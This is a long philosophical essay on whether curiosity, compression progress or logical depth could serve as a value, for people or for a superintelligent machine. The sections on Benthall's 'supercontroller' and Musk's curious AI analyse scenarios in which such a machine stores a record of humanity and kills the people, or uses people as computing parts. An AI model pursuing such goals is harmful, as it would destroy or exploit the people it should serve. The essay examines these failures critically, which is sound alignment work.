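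Looks also doubts that people simply maximise compression progress, even with the right weights. People tend to discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, treating a reward r after t days as worth about r/(1 + t). Suppose someone can have 10 units of insight on one day or 15 units the day after. Ten days ahead, these are worth 10/11 and 15/12, so she plans to wait. When the day comes, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the 10. Looks thinks the art people enjoy most controls the pace, which protects them from taking a smaller reward because it comes sooner. A detective story that revealed the murderer at the start, for example, would satisfy the reader's curiosity too early.

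In their 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also change the principle by defining interestingness as expected future progress. An agent can't decide what to study from the progress that study produces, because by then it has already put in the effort. They join the agent's compressed past B to a new object o, and write Kʳ(Bo) for the length of the shortest program that prints the two together within r steps. If this length drops as r increases, more computation would bring a breakthrough. The most interesting objects are those that shorten the description of B itself, as a theory of gravity shortens the description of an astronomer's old notebooks.

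Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. Their experiments with three very simple kinds of universal computer agree with this result. An agent should therefore continue with a subject if it has recently made discoveries about it, and move to another if it has been stuck for a long time.

The encrypting box causes no trouble in this formalism, because a short program containing the key prints the display quickly. Kʳ is therefore low for any moderate r, whether or not anybody has seen the key. But Kʳ doesn't measure how hard that program is to find, and a real agent that has to find the key still makes a great leap when the box reveals it.

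Understanding the world may still have value. An agent would build the box if compression progress were its entire utility, but someone who also values other things, such as company and a dry house, has good reasons to leave the box alone.

### Depth relative to human history

In 2014, Sebastian Benthall proposed a goal that refers to humanity directly. His LessWrong post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, imagines a "supercontroller", a machine that perfectly maximises some function of what it perceives. Benthall wanted a function that would keep it from ending human history. He chose logical depth, roughly the running time of a near-shortest program, because human culture is the product of a long computation that would take a lot of resources to repeat.

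Let u be a future state of the universe and h a description of humanity today. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u | h) is its depth for someone who already has h, or roughly the number of steps it takes to get from h to u. The original proposal was to maximise

f(u) = D(u | h) / D(u)

Benthall wanted this ratio to penalise any computation that doesn't build on human history. As he worked through the objections, he suspected that he had the formula wrong, and tried

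g(u) = (D(h) + D(u | h)) / D(u)

He then considered simply minimising D(u | h), but noticed that this might favour flattening the globe, since a featureless world takes few steps to compute from anything. He ended with the difference

d(u) = D(u) − D(u | h)

and defended it in a follow-up post. Made-up numbers show how the three formulas behave. Let D(h) be 600, in some large unit of computing time, and consider four futures. In one of them, a machine stores a complete record of today's humanity and nobody is left alive.

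| Future | D(u) | D(u given h) | f | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation continues | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 600 |
| Alien machinery replaces humanity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| The Earth is flattened | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 61 | 0 |
| Only the stored record remains | 600 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 599 |

Both ratios rank futures in the wrong order. If a future builds on humanity, having h saves a lot of work, so D(u | h) is low and f is low too. The machinery doesn't build on humanity, so it scores highest. Including D(h) makes the error larger, because dividing by the tiny depth of a flattened Earth produces an enormous number. The difference d does rank a continuing civilisation above the machinery, as Benthall intended.

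#### People as parts of a computer

The commenters' main worry was that a machine could use people to hold deep computations. One of them, Manfred, asked why the supercontroller would let a human brain go on thinking when it could make the neurons' firing patterns encode the running times of computer programs. The brain would be deep and in a sense human, but nobody would be using it to live a life. He also imagined people forced to work as parts of a giant computer.

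Benthall replied that the depth of such a factory's output wouldn't be due to humanity, since any other machinery could do the same calculations. He contrasted it with a "Montessori World" in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition, so that human experience is part of the algorithm. This is a real difference, but it is hard to see how depth would reflect it. Manfred saw no reason why the factory and Montessori World should differ predictably in depth relative to physics. A supercontroller could also give the factory problems that start from human data, such as calculating every chess game that living players might have played. Having h would then save a great deal of computation, but the workers would be no happier.

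One of Manfred's objections used a one-time pad, a long random key that makes an encrypted message unreadable to anyone without it. A deep message encrypted this way is still deep to anyone who has the pad, but to everyone else it is noise, which is shallow. If h served as the pad, D(u | h) would be greater than D(u), and f would fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Benthall had claimed for it. Benthall answered that h is a deep record, not a random key, but he agreed that something was seriously wrong with his formulas. The difference d handles this case better because it gives the encrypted universe a negative score.

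#### What the last formula rewards

A simpler problem remains. During the discussion, Benthall noted that for a deep string w,

D(x | w) > D(x) − D(w)

at least roughly. A program can always produce w first and then continue from w to x, so having w saves at most the time it takes to produce it. If we put u for x and h for w and rearrange the terms, we get

d(u) < D(h)

No future can therefore score much higher than the depth of humanity today. The stored record already has almost exactly that score, because copying h takes hardly any time once h is available. So by this measure, a future with a thousand more years of civilisation can score little more than a hard drive that holds the record.

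One commenter had described almost this outcome, with robots that scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure building and kill the people. Benthall compared such storage to freezing a patient until doctors find a cure, and thought it would still count as maintaining human existence. But doctors freeze a patient in order to revive him later, and under the final formula the supercontroller has no reason to revive the people it has stored.

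In reply to the follow-up, another commenter suggested that the machine would run h through a scrambling function repeatedly and fill the universe with the result. The output would be easy to compute with h and hard without it, but wouldn't use anything interesting in h. Benthall answered that filling the universe this way would stop at a finite depth, so it couldn't be the maximum. The inequality undermines that answer because it also limits every other future's score.

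Benthall was more modest about human welfare. A commenter had pointed out that the function gives no reason to prefer a future in which the commenter doesn't stub his toe, and that if people compute best when they are in pain, the machine might torture them. Benthall claimed to address only the problem of keeping humanity in existence, not the separate problem of creating a good world. He hoped that h, being a record of everything about humanity, would contain human values somewhere. But finding them there is most of the difficulty, and the formula includes no method for doing it. Another commenter objected that anyone who could specify h precisely could tell the machine to preserve h, without using depth.

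Manfred asked for a toy model in which Benthall could prove that the function preserves values, or at least the existence of some agent. Benthall agreed that he needed one, but neither discussion produced one. Benthall also left open which universal computer should measure the depth, and how a machine could approximate a quantity that no program can compute.

### Would a curious machine keep people?

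Elon Musk has made a less technical argument with the same aim. In a television interview in April 2023, he said that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. When he launched his company xAI that July, he said that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a universe with humanity is more interesting than one without it.

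This view has some merit. People keep producing books, inventions and quarrels that even a very capable observer couldn't easily predict, and a world that took billions of years to develop would be hard to replace. A scientist who found life on one of Jupiter's moons would hardly want to destroy it.

Musk compares a world with people only to the same world without them. A powerful agent could also build something else from the matter and energy that people need. *Unforeseen maximum* describes the general mistake, in which a designer picks the best outcome he has thought of but the machine searches a wider range. For humanity to be safe, people would have to be more interesting than anything the machine could put in their place. Orseau's original agent would prefer a wall of detuned televisions, and an agent driven by compression progress would prefer encrypting boxes. The information-seeker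 of 2013 would resist both, but it would lose interest in people as it learned to predict them.

Being interesting to an agent also gives people little protection from it. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, yet they breed them by the million, damage their genes and dissect them. Disasters can also be more interesting than peace, and historians have written far more about the years from 1939 to 1945 than about most peaceful decades. A machine that seeks information might keep people alive but cause famines, because it would learn a lot from how they cope.

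Musk could answer that he means a richer kind of curiosity than these formulas describe, one that goes with respect for what one studies. That may be a good trait to want in a machine, but then the respect would be protecting people, and curiosity alone doesn't provide respect. On the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in late 2025, Musk listed truth and beauty alongside curiosity as the things that matter most for AI, and he still held that a curious AI would rather watch humanity continue than exterminate it.

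## Is organised complexity good in itself?

Vidal and Delahaye argue that organised complexity has intrinsic value, meaning that it is good apart from any use or enjoyment anyone gets from it, and that every agent ought to protect it, whatever else the agent may prefer. This duty wouldn't depend on the agent's interest, whereas a curious machine would protect people only while it found them interesting.

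Vidal and Delahaye start from the fact that all societies condemn murder, theft and destruction, and that people also go to great trouble to save symphonies, libraries and rare species. They look for one principle behind these attitudes that covers objects as well as people. They point out that we couldn't use an ethics concerned only with humans to judge whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet full of life. In their view, a person, a symphony and a species all have a rich structure that took a long time to produce and would be hard to produce again. They conclude that this structure gives these things their value.

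### Why depth and not energy or bits

A universal ethics needs a measure that works for any object, and energy is an obvious candidate. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures a system's complexity by the rate at which energy flows through it, divided by its mass. Vidal and Delahaye object that a painting would have no complexity on this measure, because no energy flows through it. The energy used to make something is no better a guide, since an aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to make but is just a plain lump of metal. They also reject measuring complexity by the number of bits of information, because random strings have the most.

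They favour logical depth for two reasons. It starts from the shortest program, which reflects the scientist's preference for simple explanations. It also rises with the work needed to rebuild an object that nobody could get more easily, and they think such objects deserve more protection. They describe depth as a good measure "at least in a first approximation", and allow that other measures could support somewhat different ethics.

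### Preserve, augment, promote

The imperative to preserve organised complexity covers endangered species, old buildings and computer backups. Sometimes preserving what a thing does is enough. Vidal and Delahaye write that nobody misses vacuum-tube computers, because modern ones can do the same operations.

If we ought to increase organised complexity, we ought to create new theorems, new music and new forms of life. By Bennett's slow growth law, nobody can make deep things quickly from nothing, so new work has to build on old. We would also have to decide how to add up the complexity of different people and things, which Vidal and Delahaye leave open.

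Promoting organised complexity recursively means supporting whatever preserves or increases it, whatever supports that, and so on. For example, a composer writes a piece and records it so that it won't disappear. Somebody else founds a library to keep the recording, and a government collects taxes to pay for libraries. The library's burglar alarm is simple, but it has value because of what it protects. Similarly, the Earth's climate matters because living things depend on it.

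A utilitarian could combine these imperatives by maximising the growth of organised complexity. A town council with money for either a flood barrier for its archive or a new music school would then ask how much complexity each could be expected to save or create. Forecasting this would be very hard, but Vidal and Delahaye fairly reply that forecasting happiness is hard too. Logical depth cannot be computed in general, so they hope for approximations. Zenil, who also bases an ethics on logical depth, even considers an uncomputable framework desirable, because it gives direction without a fixed end point. He proposes constrained versions for more immediate decisions, and the council would need one of these.

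One of Vidal and Delahaye's examples fits the theory badly. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians published large tables of prime numbers, and it made sense to keep them. Modern algorithms generate primes so fast that storing such tables is now a waste of space. The invention of the computer didn't change the tables' depth, which is a mathematical property, but it did reduce the work they saved their owners, and saving work is a kind of usefulness.

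### Leibniz's best world

In 1686, Leibniz argued in *Discourse on Metaphysics* (2004 translation) that a perfect God must have chosen the best possible world, and that this is the one "simplest in general rules and richest in phenomena". Order alone couldn't single it out, because any world would follow some rule. Even if somebody scatters dots on a page at random, some formula will describe a line through all of them. When the rule is very complex, we see the result as irregular.

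This is close to the idea of a short program with an elaborate output. Lane (2010), in *Leibniz's Best World Claim Restructured*, measures the simplicity of a world's laws by their Kolmogorov complexity. For richness, Lane uses a measure of variety devised by the physicists Julian Barbour and Lee Smolin. Variety is higher when it is easier to tell where one is by looking around, so an old town with winding streets has more variety than a grid of identical blocks.

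Nicolas Malebranche, a contemporary of Leibniz, thought that God had accepted a less perfect world, with congenital deformities in it, because preventing them would have required more complicated laws. According to Strickland's (2020) guide to the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, Leibniz adopted the idea of simple laws but denied that they made the world less perfect. He told Malebranche in a 1679 letter that simple laws leave room for the most things, whereas using other laws would be like building with round stones, which waste more space than they fill.

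It is less clear why richness should be good. Lane finds two answers in Leibniz. One is that existence is good in itself, so the more kinds of thing there are, the better. This is close to what Vidal and Delahaye believe. The other is that a varied and orderly world gives minds the most to understand and enjoy. In the *Discourse*, Leibniz calls the happiness of minds God's principal aim, as far as the general harmony permits, and writes that a single mind is worth a whole world. Rutherford, in *The Actual World*, describes how Leibniz tried to reconcile the two answers by making rational beings part of the world's perfection, because they understand its order and add to it. Leibniz therefore only partly supports Vidal and Delahaye, since a world just as rich but full of wretched minds would not fulfil God's principal aim.

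### Nozick's unity in diversity

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which is high when very diverse parts form a unified whole. The blog post *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs his argument as an inference to the best explanation. People rank a painting higher if it unifies diverse colours, forms and themes. They rank Newton's theory above Kepler's because it explains a wider range of facts. They value a human being above a worm, whose body coordinates far fewer kinds of parts. Organic unity would explain all three rankings, so it is probably what people value.

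Vidal and Delahaye's argument is much like Nozick's and shares its weaknesses. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* criticises Nozick for citing sources that agree with him without surveying the fields or engaging with contrary views. Even if the rankings are as he describes, another property could explain them. For instance, people may value humans above worms because humans feel and understand more. Explaining what people value also doesn't show that they are right to value it. Nozick was more cautious than Vidal and Delahaye in allowing that other things, such as pleasure, might also be valuable.

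### Floridi's information ethics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that being is more fundamental to ethics than life or pain, and he understands being as information. He concludes that every information entity has at least a minimal moral claim to respect. His "infosphere" contains all such entities, together with their properties and relations. In *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders characterise evil actions as those that increase entropy. They define an ordering for this purpose, so by "entropy" they mean roughly the damage or destruction of entities, not average surprisal.

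Floridi's claim is wider than Vidal and Delahaye's. As Brey (2008) explains it, information objects have an inalienable worth simply because they are information objects. A file of random digits would then deserve a little respect, although it has almost no logical depth. Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, concludes that Floridi's arguments are insufficient and that the thesis is intuitively implausible. *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* also criticises the way Floridi builds value into his account of what exists. Himma's appeal to intuition is strong for the random digits, since few people would feel even slightly guilty about deleting them. Vidal and Delahaye have an advantage here, because valuing logical depth avoids this objection.

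### The genius

Vidal and Delahaye raise several hard cases for their own ethics. They admit that applying it strictly would, at first sight, mean valuing a genius more than an average person. They answer that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would create serious social and political difficulties. Equal rights therefore seem to them the solution most compatible with democracy, and so with "global social efficiency".

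Whether this answer works depends on what the society is supposed to be efficient at. If the aim is to produce organised complexity, equal rights are justified only while they serve that aim. Rulers who found that they got more science and music by giving a gifted minority power over everyone else would have a duty to do so. If people have equal rights whether or not this produces more complexity, equality is a second value that doesn't come from complexity. Vidal and Delahaye don't say which they mean. But they assume that lives have equal value before they mention efficiency, and much of their reply's appeal seems to come from that assumption.

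The reply also moves from worth to rights. Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, one of whom is a genius, and nobody will ever know that she had a choice. Saving the genius would cause no political difficulties, so the ethics still gives her a reason to leave the other swimmer to drown.

A defender could say instead that two people differ only slightly in depth, because both bodies are the result of billions of years of evolution. Vidal and Delahaye leave open whether to count a person's history from birth, from the origin of life or from the origin of the universe. Counting from the origin of life would make people nearly equal, but it might also give a mouse almost as much depth as a person, since its ancestors have been evolving for just as long. If the count started at birth, the mouse would rank far below an adult human, but a newborn baby would be worth much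 less than a professor.

### The murderer and the dictator

If organised complexity is good in itself, a murderer might seem to deserve respect, because his body and brain are complex. Vidal and Delahaye reply that his effects on others also matter. He has destroyed another person's complexity and may destroy more, and leaving him free would disrupt the society around him. But executing him would destroy his own complexity too. A good solution protects both the murderer and everybody else, as modern societies generally try to do.

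This is Vidal and Delahaye's best reply. It leads to a sensible policy, and it explains why a murderer doesn't lose all protection. But on their view, the wrong he did to his victim was a loss of structure. They say that hurting a person is bad because it makes her less effective and damages her structural richness. An hour of torture that left no lasting injury might do very little to reduce her effectiveness or her structural richness, and the memory of it would even add to her history.

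Dictatorship is a harder case for Vidal and Delahaye. They would compare a dictatorship and a democracy of about equal complexity today by how well each could preserve complexity and create more. They think democracies do better because democracies favour diversity, art, science and "the flourishing of people". They also accept that totalitarian societies would be preferable if they did better.

They are right to state that consequence openly, and they may be right about the facts. But a regime that tortured its critics would be wrong to do so even if it also built observatories that added more complexity than the critics' unwritten poems would have. The flourishing of people is also an odd item on their list. If it means only that people become more complex, it adds nothing, and if it means that their lives go well, it brings in a value other than complexity.

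### The black square

Minimalist art is a problem because some admired works have hardly any structure. A computer can draw a plain black square, such as the one Kazimir Malevich painted in 1915, in a moment. Vidal and Delahaye answer that the content of such a work may lie in the new relations it establishes with the world. This sounds right as art criticism, but it doesn't fit their measure. A program that had already generated the history of art up to 1915 could add a black square in a few more steps, so the square adds hardly any depth to that history.

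They could make better use of their imperative to promote complexity recursively. Malevich's black square influenced a lot of later art, so, like a library, it was valuable because it helped others produce complex things. That argument would justify protecting it, but would also imply that an equally good black square that influenced nobody was worth almost nothing.

Another objection is that minimalist works sell for large sums. Vidal and Delahaye reply that prices depend on rarity and buyers' tastes, and that a lethal weapon can be expensive without being good. This is correct, but it doesn't address people who admire a simple painting they don't intend to sell.

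### Elaborate suffering

In an earlier section, swapping the words "pleasure" and "pain" in a description of a world left its complexity almost unchanged. Complex things also cause some real suffering. Lane, writing about Leibniz, remarks that someone with a chronic illness is unlikely to feel joy at the subtle complexity of the pathogen that causes it.

The Guinea worm is a parasite that can grow to about a metre long under a person's skin before it comes out through a painful blister. Health workers have almost eradicated it. Vidal and Delahaye's ethics provides a reason to save the worm, because it has a long evolutionary history and they give special importance to endangered species, whose complexity nobody could recover once they were gone.

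Vidal and Delahaye could reply that infected people can't work or study, or that biologists could store the worm's genome and let the animal die out. Both replies are reasonable, and together they probably justify eradication, but the pain of the blister isn't part of either. Vidal and Delahaye treat happiness as important because of its effects. They say that pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and reproducing, that stress makes animals less fit to reproduce, and that positive emotions help people develop themselves and their relationships.

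This becomes a serious problem when relieving pain would have no lasting effects. Suppose a woman with a few hours to live is in severe pain and alone with a nurse. Morphine would stop the pain, but it wouldn't lead her to write or teach anything more, and her memories will soon be gone. If it shortened her life by a few minutes, the imperative to preserve would even count slightly against giving it. A defender can say that a society that abandoned its dying would become anxious and less creative, which may be true. But the woman's pain is already a sufficient reason for the nurse to give her morphine, even if nobody else ever learned of it.

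### Simple contentment

A man with advanced dementia listens to the same song every afternoon and is happy while it lasts. He learns nothing from it and soon forgets it. The ethics of organised complexity implies that he should be protected, because his body and brain are enormously complex. But they are about as complex on an afternoon when nobody plays the song, so on this view his enjoyment counts for almost nothing.

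The defender might look for complexity in the enjoyment itself. To explain why enjoying a song is better for someone than being frightened and confused, they would then have to show that contentment is always the more complex state. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since a great deal happens in the brain in both cases.

### Long computation that benefits nobody

Bitcoin is a digital currency, and its blockchain is the shared record of every payment made with it. Vidal and Delahaye write that this record has great logical depth, which makes it almost impossible to forge in practice. They present the blockchain as an example of the link between logical depth and intrinsic value.

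They seem to be right about the depth. To add a block of payments to the chain, a computer has to find a number that gives a result starting with enough zeros when it is scrambled together with the block in a prescribed way. As far as anyone knows, the only method is to try one number after another. If the result has to start with 80 zeros, this takes about 2⁸⁰ tries, or roughly a million billion billion.

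Two programs could print the chain. One contains all the winning numbers and copies them out, which is quick. The other leaves them out and searches for them again, which makes it about 80 bits shorter per block but extremely slow. Over a million blocks, the copying program is about 80 million bits longer than it needs to be, so it fails Bennett's test at any significance level much below that. Unless somebody discovers a faster way to find the numbers, the chain's depth is the time the searches took.

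The depth is useful because anyone who wanted to alter an old payment would have to repeat the searches from that block onwards. But that is extrinsic value, like that of a burglar alarm. To test for intrinsic value, suppose computers build an equally long chain for a currency nobody owns, with no payments in it. The searches are just as long, so the empty chain is about as deep as the real one. If its designers require 81 zeros instead of 80, each search takes twice as long and uses twice the electricity, and each block becomes twice as deep. On Vidal and Delahaye's view, this should make the chain better in itself, although it does nobody any good. An honest bank could record Bitcoin's payments without any of these searches, and its record would be much shallower but no less useful to its customers.

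Vidal and Delahaye can reply that an empty chain wastes electricity that could have powered a university, because they value energy for the organised complexity that people could build with it. But the chain is itself organised complexity by their measure, so the electricity is wasted only if the university would produce more depth with it than the chain does. Nobody knows how to make that comparison, and the chain might produce more.

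A defender could also replace logical depth, since it was only a first approximation. The new measure would have to count the computation behind a symphony and ignore the computation behind the empty chain. The most natural way to tell them apart is that somebody can enjoy, understand or use the symphony, but a measure based on that would then depend on what people want and feel.

### The hedonist and the preference theorist

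A hedonist can explain these last cases easily. On the hedonistic theory, as Sprigge (2000) states it, experiences are intrinsically good insofar as they are pleasurable and intrinsically bad insofar as they are painful, and other things are valuable only as means. The dying woman needs morphine because she is in pain, the song is good because the man enjoys it, and the empty chain is worthless. Nagel (1986), in *Pleasure and Pain*, argues that pain is bad from a detached point of view as well as from the sufferer's own. If so, everybody has a reason to relieve pain, however simple or complex it is.

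Hedonism also weakens the argument about the distant planet. If the life there includes animals that can feel, a hedonist has a reason to spare them that doesn't depend on complexity. Vidal and Delahaye's objection applies to theories that count only human happiness, but most hedonists would care about anything that can feel pleasure or pain.

A preference theorist holds that an outcome is good to the extent that it gives people, and perhaps animals, what they want. Vidal and Delahaye argue that value can differ from taste, using the example of someone who prefers reading an airport novel to reading one by a Nobel prize-winner. If she had to destroy the last copy of one of them, she might still keep the prize-winner's. The preference theorist can easily explain this by saying that she has two preferences, one about how to spend her evening and one about which books should exist. The theorist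 can also explain her choice if she would rather save the airport novel because her mother wrote it.

### What the defender can still say

Hedonism and preference theory both have trouble with things that nobody will ever experience or think about. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined a very beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. A similar question arises if someone has to destroy one of two remote planets that no feeling creature will ever live on or visit. One is covered in forests with millions of species of plants and microbes, and the other is bare gravel. Many people would spare the forests, and neither theory can easily explain why, except by pointing to the preferences of the person choosing.

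This is the defender's best evidence, but it isn't decisive. Anyone who imagines the forests is in a sense looking at them, so the pleasure of the view may influence her judgement. By 1912, Moore himself had come to think that nothing is intrinsically good unless it involves some consciousness. Even if the forests are good in themselves, that may be because they are alive or beautiful rather than because they are complex. To separate these features, we can replace the gravel with a planet-sized archive of empty blockchains, deeper than everything in the forests. Most people would probably still save the forests, which suggests that they care about life or beauty more than about depth.

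The most promising defence follows Nozick in treating organised complexity as one good among several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, most philosophers who have written about what has intrinsic value have rejected hedonism. William Frankena's list of goods, one of the longest, includes life, pleasure, knowledge and "harmony, proportion in objects contemplated". *Value Theory* (2014) argues that there is no good reason to expect all intrinsic values to reduce to one, and that a theory shouldn't ignore convincing values for simplicity.

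On this view, the nurse gives morphine because pain is bad, the regime shouldn't torture its critics however many observatories it builds, and the lifeguard owes both swimmers the same concern because people are equal. Organised complexity could still be a reason to save a forest or a manuscript when nothing more urgent is at stake. But a defender of this view would have to say how much complexity matters compared with other goods, which logical depth doesn't measure. A utilitarian who accepted the view could count complexity as part of what should be maximised, but not as all of it.

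## Is a second copy of a good state worth less than the first?

A utilitarian who counts complexity among the goods has to decide how to add it up. Utilitarians usually add happiness like money: if one happy life is worth 50, two such lives are worth 100, however alike they are. Complexity doesn't add up like this. The Kolmogorov complexity of two things together is roughly

K(x, y) ≈ K(x) + K(y | x)

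where K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y if it already has x. Two unrelated novels take about as many bits together as they do separately. If y is a copy of x, the program only has to print x again, so the second copy adds a handful of bits.

Suppose computers run a thousand identical human lives, and describing one of them takes a trillion bits. We can describe them all by describing one life and adding an instruction to repeat it a thousand times. The number 1,000 takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the whole description takes about a trillion and ten bits. Describing a thousand lives with nothing in common would take a thousand trillion. Logical depth treats copies in much the same way, because copying a finished life is quick compared with computing it.

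The figure of ten bits assumes that the computers stand in a neat row. If somebody scatters them at random among a billion places, a full description must also locate each one, which takes up to 30 bits per computer. That is still tiny next to a trillion bits. But anyone who valued joint complexity would have to prefer the scattered computers to the row, although nobody living inside them could tell the difference.

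### Switching off 999 of them

If the thousand lives are happy and an engineer switches off 999 of the computers, the world's informational complexity falls by ten bits out of a trillion, while total happiness, summed across the lives, falls by 99.9%.

Suffering makes the result harder to accept. Complexity is never negative, so equating it with utility would count a life of agony as good. A defender could let complexity determine only how much an experience matters, and let the feeling determine whether it is good or bad. But then ending 999 of a thousand identical lives of agony would remove about ten bits of evil and leave a trillion. If the engineer stopped the lives one after another, the first 999 stops would remove almost none of the evil and the last would remove nearly all of it, although each ends the same pain.

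Intuitions about happy copies are less clear. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that our world is one of 100 identical simulations that never diverge. Their owners are running out of money and can either keep one simulation for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, so someone who adds up the copies' utilities is indifferent. Wei Dai would keep one for certain, because losing extra copies seems to matter little while one survives.

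Most of the commenters who gave a preference seem to agree, but at these odds the two options are equal for anyone who adds the copies' utilities, so even a slight bias against repetition is enough to decide the choice. We could measure the bias with Ramsey's method, by raising the chance of saving all 100 until people switch to the gamble. Someone who adds utilities will switch as soon as the chance exceeds 1%, while someone who values joint complexity will hold out until it is practically 100%, because the other 99 copies are worth only about seven bits to her. One commenter already prefers the gamble at 1%, because all the copies would share the risk, whereas the safe option condemns 99 of them.

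### Dust specks

The 2012 post *complexity based moral values*, by the user Dmytry, uses this feature of complexity to explain some moral intuitions. Dmytry compares combining people's interests to joining strings of text. The complexity of the joined string is close to the sum of the parts' complexities when the parts have little in common, and falls below it as they share more. He thinks that our moral intuitions similarly give duplicates of a person that diverged only a few minutes ago less than the sum of their separate values. In the comments he imagines ten duplicates whose brains a machine synchronises every 20 seconds, and doesn't think their number would justify cutting up somebody else to provide them with organs.

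Dmytry applies the idea to the well-known puzzle of whether it is worse for one person to suffer prolonged torture or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. (The number is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes.) If harms add up, the specks are worse, however little each one matters. He answers that the torture can easily be more complex than even infinitely many specks.

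This works only if the specks are almost exactly alike. Suppose the torture takes a trillion bits to describe, and each speck takes 100 bits of its own, for when it landed and how much it stung. Ten billion specks then equal the torture, and 3^^^3 is incomparably more than ten billion. If there is no chance variation at all, the measure makes torturing everybody no worse than torturing one person. A program that already has a full description of the world and its laws can work out the effects of either instruction from the instruction alone. "Torture this person" has to pick out one person among eight billion, which takes about 33 bits that "torture everybody" doesn't need, so the second instruction is slightly shorter.

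Commenters on Dmytry's post disputed the more basic idea that people value complexity. One compared complexity in morality to consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent, but somebody who aims at consistency may give up a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, the things people value are complex, but complexity may be a result of what they value rather than something to aim at. Another commenter remarked that people want you to be happy because you enjoy a work of art, not because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars you passed is prime. Dmytry replied that the divisor is far simpler than the perception of art. That is true, but a third commenter repaired the example by imagining a pill that ties your happiness to a much more complex rule, unrelated to anything you now enjoy, and few people would take such a pill.

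Dmytry agreed with a further objection, that pursuing complexity literally would mean pursuing entropy, for instance by heating people to the highest possible temperature. He suggested that we mentally compress random noise because we don't care about its exact content. If so, what we care about determines what counts as complex, and the measure can't explain why we care. Wei Dai told him that the idea occurs to many clever people, and that nobody seems to have found a formal measure that matches human values.

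### Boredom and strangers

In the same discussion, Dmytry recommended an earlier post by Wei Dai as a better explanation of his idea. Wei Dai asks how much you would pay to see a typical film once, and how much to see it 100 times. He then asks the same about saving one stranger and saving 100. Most people would pay far less than 100 times as much in either case. We call this boredom when it applies to films, but psychologists call it scope insensitivity when it applies to strangers. Yudkowsky has treated scope insensitivity as an error in arithmetic, and boredom as a gift of evolution that we should keep.

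Wei Dai doubts that poor arithmetic explains why people value saving additional strangers less than the first, since people easily multiply by eight in other contexts and the effect begins with the second stranger. He adds that saving two people may not feel twice as good as saving one, but a person can still decide to give each life the same weight. Nobody recommends giving every viewing of a film the same weight, because a film is worth watching only for the pleasure it gives. He therefore proposes that an argument for valuing every life equally must not work just as well for every viewing of a film. "Saving a stranger feels good" fails this test, since watching a good film feels good too.

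A better argument is that the hundredth viewing is dull because the viewer remembers the other 99, and identical copies don't remember living the life before. Each copy is like the hundredth stranger, who has only one life and wants it as much as the first stranger did. Boredom therefore gives us a reason to put variety into a life, but hardly a reason to discount a second copy of it.

### One experience or two?

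Perhaps two brains in exactly the same state have only one experience between them, so there is no second experience to count. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view Unification. He defends the opposite view, Duplication, on which there are two experiences that feel the same.

Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would cause no further pain, which Bostrom finds implausible. He adds that our universe may well be infinite, in which case chance processes almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause or prevent any experience, because all of them would exist anyway. A brain might even stop producing experience when it entered a state that some brain in a distant galaxy had already been in.

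Bostrom found one explicit supporter of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps small pieces between them until all their matter has changed places. If you began at one end, you are now at the other, but there was no moment when you moved. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there were two experiences throughout, whichever brain one calls "you".

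Bostrom concludes from a thought experiment that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction. Suppose a computer runs a conscious mind, and engineers split every wire and component lengthwise until they have two computers running the same program. If the insulation between the halves works only some of the time, there may be no sharp point at which one mind becomes two.

His case for Duplication seems good, and the argument from an infinite universe also counts against valuing joint complexity. If every possible life already exists somewhere, another life of any kind adds almost nothing to the description of the whole, because "everything possible" is very simple to describe. Similarly, a short program can print a library of all possible million-bit books, although most of the books are individually complex. Burning a random half of them would greatly increase the library's complexity,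 because a description would then have to specify which books survived.

### A thousand Alices

Someone can accept that every copy has its own experience and still think that repeating the experience is worth little. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) isolates the question of what repetition is worth with a thought experiment. Alice and many other 21-year-olds are dying, but doctors can scan their brains and continue their lives inside sealed computers. The doctors can run N different patients' lives once each or run Alice's life N times. All the lives would be equally good, nobody outside would observe them, and Alice's copies wouldn't know about one another. If the values of the lives simply add up, the doctors should run Alice's life N times, because one scan costs less than N scans.

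Kent distinguishes replication futility, the view that repeats add nothing, from replication inferiority, the view that N Alices are only worth less than N different people. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. But he admits that the usual explanation for diminishing value doesn't apply. We enjoy the eleventh orange less than the first because we have already had ten, whereas no one person experiences the lives of several Alices.

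He also mentions fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice N lives and the other patients none. This is a good reason to scan the others, but it doesn't show that a second Alice is worth less than the first. We could still ask whether she is if Alice were the only patient and no one was treated unfairly.

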